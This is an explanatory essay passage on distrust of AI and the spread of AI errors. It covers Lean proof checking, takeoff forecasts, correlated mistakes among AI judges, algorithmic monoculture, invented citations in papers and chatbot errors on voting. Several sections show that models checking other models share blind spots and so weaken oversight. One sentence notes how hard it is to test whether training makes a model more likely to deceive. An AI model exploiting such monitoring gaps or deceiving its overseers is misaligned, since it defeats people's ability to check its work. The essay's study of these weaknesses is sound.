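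Outside evaluators may also find it harder to tell when a model is too capable to release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

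### Proofs that nobody has to trust

Some results need almost no human review, because a computer can check them. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, was ready the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October.

A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program checks that each step follows, by fixed rules, from the basic assumptions of mathematics or from earlier steps. The program applies the same rules whether the author is a famous mathematician, a student or an AI system, so nobody has to trust the author. Human referees can take months to check a long proof in ordinary language, and they may still miss a gap.

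People still have to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean file mistakenly defines a prime as any whole number above zero. The computer will accept a proof, because 4 is 1 + 3, 6 is 1 + 5 and so on, but that proof doesn't establish the original claim. A mathematician can find this mistake by reading the definitions and the statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

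Software tests give weaker protection, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested case. Even so, AI can do much longer tasks when the result is easy to verify. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured in human working time, was about 20 times greater for easily verified software tasks than for METR's tasks. A system that could do half of METR's 10-hour tasks would therefore do half of the easily verified tasks that take a person 200 hours.

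In the review-time model, a quick automatic check has the same effect as cutting review from 20 hours to 5 or fewer, and nobody has to be less careful. Much AI research allows such checks, since a program can measure whether a new training method lowers loss or makes a model run faster. It is much harder to test whether the method has made the model more likely to deceive people. A hospital can't write "this is the right treatment for this patient" as a statement for Lean to check. Distrust is therefore likely to slow medicine more than mathematics or AI research, even if doctors and mathematicians are equally sceptical.

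### Which dates should move?

A forecast of takeoff contains several dates, and outside distrust affects them differently. Alexander gives separate estimates in *My AI Opinions* (2026).

| What Alexander forecasts | His median | Likely effect of outside distrust |
|---|---|---|
| AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs | 2034 | Little |
| Time from then until AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 4 years | Little |
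| Time from the first date until AI does half of all knowledge jobs | 10 years | Longer |

In most of the futures he considers, AI exceeds the best humans before ordinary human-level AI has finished spreading. The two are about six years apart in his median estimates. If distrust made AI take two years longer to spread, the gap would grow to eight years, but the dates for AI's capabilities would not change.

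How much delay to add for distrust depends on how the forecaster arrived at the original figure. Alexander bases his ten years partly on the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to reach most jobs once it had become invaluable. Many people distrusted computers too, so a forecast based on such a precedent already includes an ordinary amount of distrust. The forecaster should adjust only for whatever extra distrust AI attracts.

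The extra delay from distrust seems small for most office work. The average preference for human over AI advice is modest and has been shrinking, and many people who say they distrust AI use it anyway. Allowing a year or two for distrust is reasonable, though no study has measured the delay directly. Delays could be far longer in medicine and aviation, but they come mainly from approval, liability and payment rules. Alexander attributes almost all of the chance of a gap longer than ten years to regulation, though he notes that regulation has so far delayed Waymo by only about five years.

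Very capable AI could shorten the delays that don't come from distrust. Alexander expects it to do much of its own installation, such as connecting a firm's systems and training the staff. Suppose AI's impact is delayed by ten years, two of them because of excessive distrust. If AI cuts the other eight years to two, the total delay falls to four years, and distrust accounts for half of it instead of a fifth. A forecaster who expects fast progress should therefore expect a shorter delay but attribute a larger share of it to distrust.

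Customers' distrust of AI is little reason to forecast slower growth in its capabilities. Binding limits on training would be a good reason, whether companies adopted them together or governments imposed them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will affect the world slowly also depends on what happens inside the laboratories. They concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

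## How do AI errors spread when checking is uneven?

Even if distrust does little to slow AI, it could still limit the damage from AI's mistakes. This depends less on how much people doubt AI overall than on whether they doubt the outputs that are wrong. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 AI outputs, 100 of them wrong, and each rejects 200.

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Errors that get through |
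|---|---|---|---|
| Office that rejects at random | 20 | 180 | 80 |
| Office that looks for likely errors | 80 | 120 | 20 |

In a survey, the two offices would look equally sceptical, but the first lets through four times as many errors. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people judging used cars behaved more like the first office, because they were only somewhat more likely to reject wrong advice than correct advice.

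### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Many organisations ask several people, or several AI systems, to check the same output. If three reviewers each catch half of the errors, and their misses are independent, 12.5% of the errors pass (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if all three defer to the same source, they miss the same errors, and 50% pass, as many as with one reviewer.

Reviewers can also miss the same errors without consulting each other. Suppose half of the errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and each of three reviewers catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches half of the errors overall. Almost no easy errors get past all three, but 73% of the hard ones do, so about 36% of all errors pass.

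Errors that several reviewers make on the same cases are called *correlated errors*. A standard formula converts a panel of reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of reviewers and *ρ* is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones. A panel with that correlation can never be equivalent to more than 5 independent reviewers (1 ÷ 0.2), however large it is.

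### AI systems that make the same mistakes

Using one AI model to check another works best if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers tempt people too. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

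In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

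More recent models make fewer mistakes but seem to share more of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases, both would be wrong by chance in about 0.6%. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 5% of cases, so when one is wrong, the other is wrong too about 60% of the time.

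The strongest models from different companies shared about as many errors with each other as three Google models did, so using models from different companies did not solve the problem. Weaker models can make a panel more independent but also add too many errors of their own. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but improved the majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%. The three strongest models on their own reached 93.3%.

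A majority vote among models can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but a user would not know which one to believe. A different kind of check, such as a database lookup or a person with separate information, may help more than another model.

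### Many firms, one algorithm

Organisations that buy the same system can lose their independence from one another, which is why financial regulators worry about banks depending on a few AI suppliers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

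Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, both firms may choose the algorithm even though they would make better hires if both used recruiters. The table uses invented scores for the average quality of one firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses a recruiter** | 76 | 75 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 79 | 75.5 |

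Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each scores 75.5 instead of 76. The firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. A recruiter would have assessed the candidates independently and might have noticed someone the algorithm underrated.

The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, because both firms then hire the best people available. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

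Overall welfare can hide what happens to individual applicants, though. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked people at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Many of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but someone whom the models wrongly reject has fewer chances of finding a firm that disagrees.

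### When people copy an error

An error that gets past its reviewers can spread when people reuse the document that contains it. Suppose people copy each uncorrected error into *m* later documents, and someone catches each copy with probability *c*. Each error then leads to

*m* × (1 − *c*)

uncorrected errors in the next round. Errors multiply if this number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. The table starts with 100 errors and assumes that people copy each one into three documents.

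| Catch rate | New errors per old error | Errors in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 759 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 59 |

Errors can still do damage before they die out. At a catch rate of 70%, the original 100 would eventually grow to a total of 1,000, counting every round. Errors die out only if the catch rate exceeds 1 − 1 ÷ *m*, where *m* is the number of times people copy each error. That threshold is 67% for three copies and 90% for ten, so a widely used template needs much more careful checking than a memo that few people read.

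This model assumes that every error has the same *m* and *c*, that the supply of new documents never runs out, and that nobody corrects earlier copies. In practice, most errors probably never get copied, but a few get copied very often. The catch rate can also change, since people tend to check a tool less as it improves.

An average catch rate can be misleading too. Suppose half of all writers catch 90% of the errors in what they copy, and the other half catch 30%. If everyone copies from everyone, the average catch rate is 60% and each error leads to 1.2 new ones. But if each group copies only from its own members, each error leads to 0.3 new ones among the careful writers and 2.1 among the careless ones. One error in the careless group becomes about 41 by the fifth round, compared with about 2.5 if the groups mix.

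### Invented references in science

Scientific papers offer some of the best evidence on how well people catch AI errors, because a cited work either exists or does not. For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references had always failed to match for reasons such as typing errors, so the researchers measured how much the failure rate rose after chatbots became common. They estimate that papers in four large collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued through December.

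A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), also found a steep rise in invented references, but a much lower rate than Zhao and colleagues did. It found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for biomedical journal articles in August 2025 works out at about one invented reference for every seven papers. Their method would also count references that failed to match for any other new reason, which may explain part of the gap.

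Counts also rose in individual fields. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at a computing-education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

An invented reference has to get past several people to reach a journal. An author asks a chatbot for sources and does not look them all up. The author may then post the paper on a site such as arXiv, where moderators screen submissions. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references get past arXiv's moderators. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, and they probably catch the rest by rejecting papers with other weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues also traced papers from bioRxiv,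 a similar site for biology, and found that 85% of the invented references in them were still there in the journal versions.

At a catch rate of 15%, invented references would multiply if researchers copied each one into more than about 1.2 later papers on average. Nobody has measured how often researchers copy them, and the true number may be far below that. Zhao and colleagues tracked references in bulk rather than following individual invented titles from paper to paper. But they found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and are cited in other papers. Some of these citations may be copies, and others may have arisen when similar models gave several authors the same invented title.

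Either way, these entries undermine later checks, because an author who searches for the title will find it listed. Even Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. Their estimate may therefore leave out the invented references that spread furthest.

### Voters who ask a chatbot

Usually, nobody reviews a chatbot's answer about how to vote before the voter sees it. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 14% of the answers on voting logistics in October 2026 were wrong or outdated.

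A similar test in June produced a similar rate. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots about voting in ten US states. They found that 12% of the answers in English and 18% of those in Spanish were inaccurate or outdated. Another 16% of the English answers were unclear or left out something a voter might need. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark put election day on 4 November, a day late. The researchers chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the national rate may be lower. They also reached five of the six chatbots through developer tools, which may lack safeguards that ordinary users get.

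A chatbot's errors can reach many people without anyone copying them. If 10,000 voters ask it about a deadline and 12% receive a wrong date, it has misinformed 1,200 people. A wrong date on a county's website could mislead just as many, but one complaint might be enough to get it corrected for everyone. Chatbot users see different answers in private, so mistakes are harder for others to notice.

Some tests show rapid improvement. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports factual errors in 6.9% of Google's AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, but none in early 2026. The 2026 questions covered only three states and mostly routine matters, and ChatGPT still left out candidates in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor.

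Companies can also correct errors at the source. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company built voting information into ChatGPT using data that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials. Correcting that data can help every later user, including those who would never have doubted the answer.

But progress is uneven. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test in which four chatbots made factual errors in nearly 36% of their answers to election questions. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites tests by NewsGuard, which rates news sources. In August 2025, leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in these tests, up from 18% a year earlier.

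Voters can catch some of these mistakes by comparing sources, but a second chatbot may repeat the first one's error. The state's election website is a better check because the officials who set the deadlines publish them there. In States United's early 2026 tests, ChatGPT mentioned that website in only 39% of its answers.

### Doubt that also stops true warnings

Doubting all AI statements equally can stop errors from spreading, but it also stops accurate information. Suppose people copy each AI statement they accept into three later documents. If they reject 70% of all statements, each error produces an average of 0.9 copies, so errors eventually die out, but so do true statements, including warnings and corrections. If they instead reject 70% of errors and only 10% of true statements, errors die out just as fast, while each true statement produces an average of 2.7 copies.

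Detection tools can help people doubt more selectively if someone checks what the tools flag. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as invented. It was cautious in confirming them, so a few of the others may also have been invented. But an editor who deleted all 464 would have removed about 14 unconfirmed references for every one confirmed as invented.

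Chatbots also correct false beliefs, and people who dismiss everything chatbots say will miss those corrections. De la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections, such as fraud in postal voting. The chatbots refuted most of these claims in English, and none endorsed them in more than 4% of its answers. Much like the Sukhoi captain who switched off a correct terrain warning, a voter who ignores chatbots and goes back to the social media post that made the false claim is worse off, though a voter who reads the state's website instead loses little.
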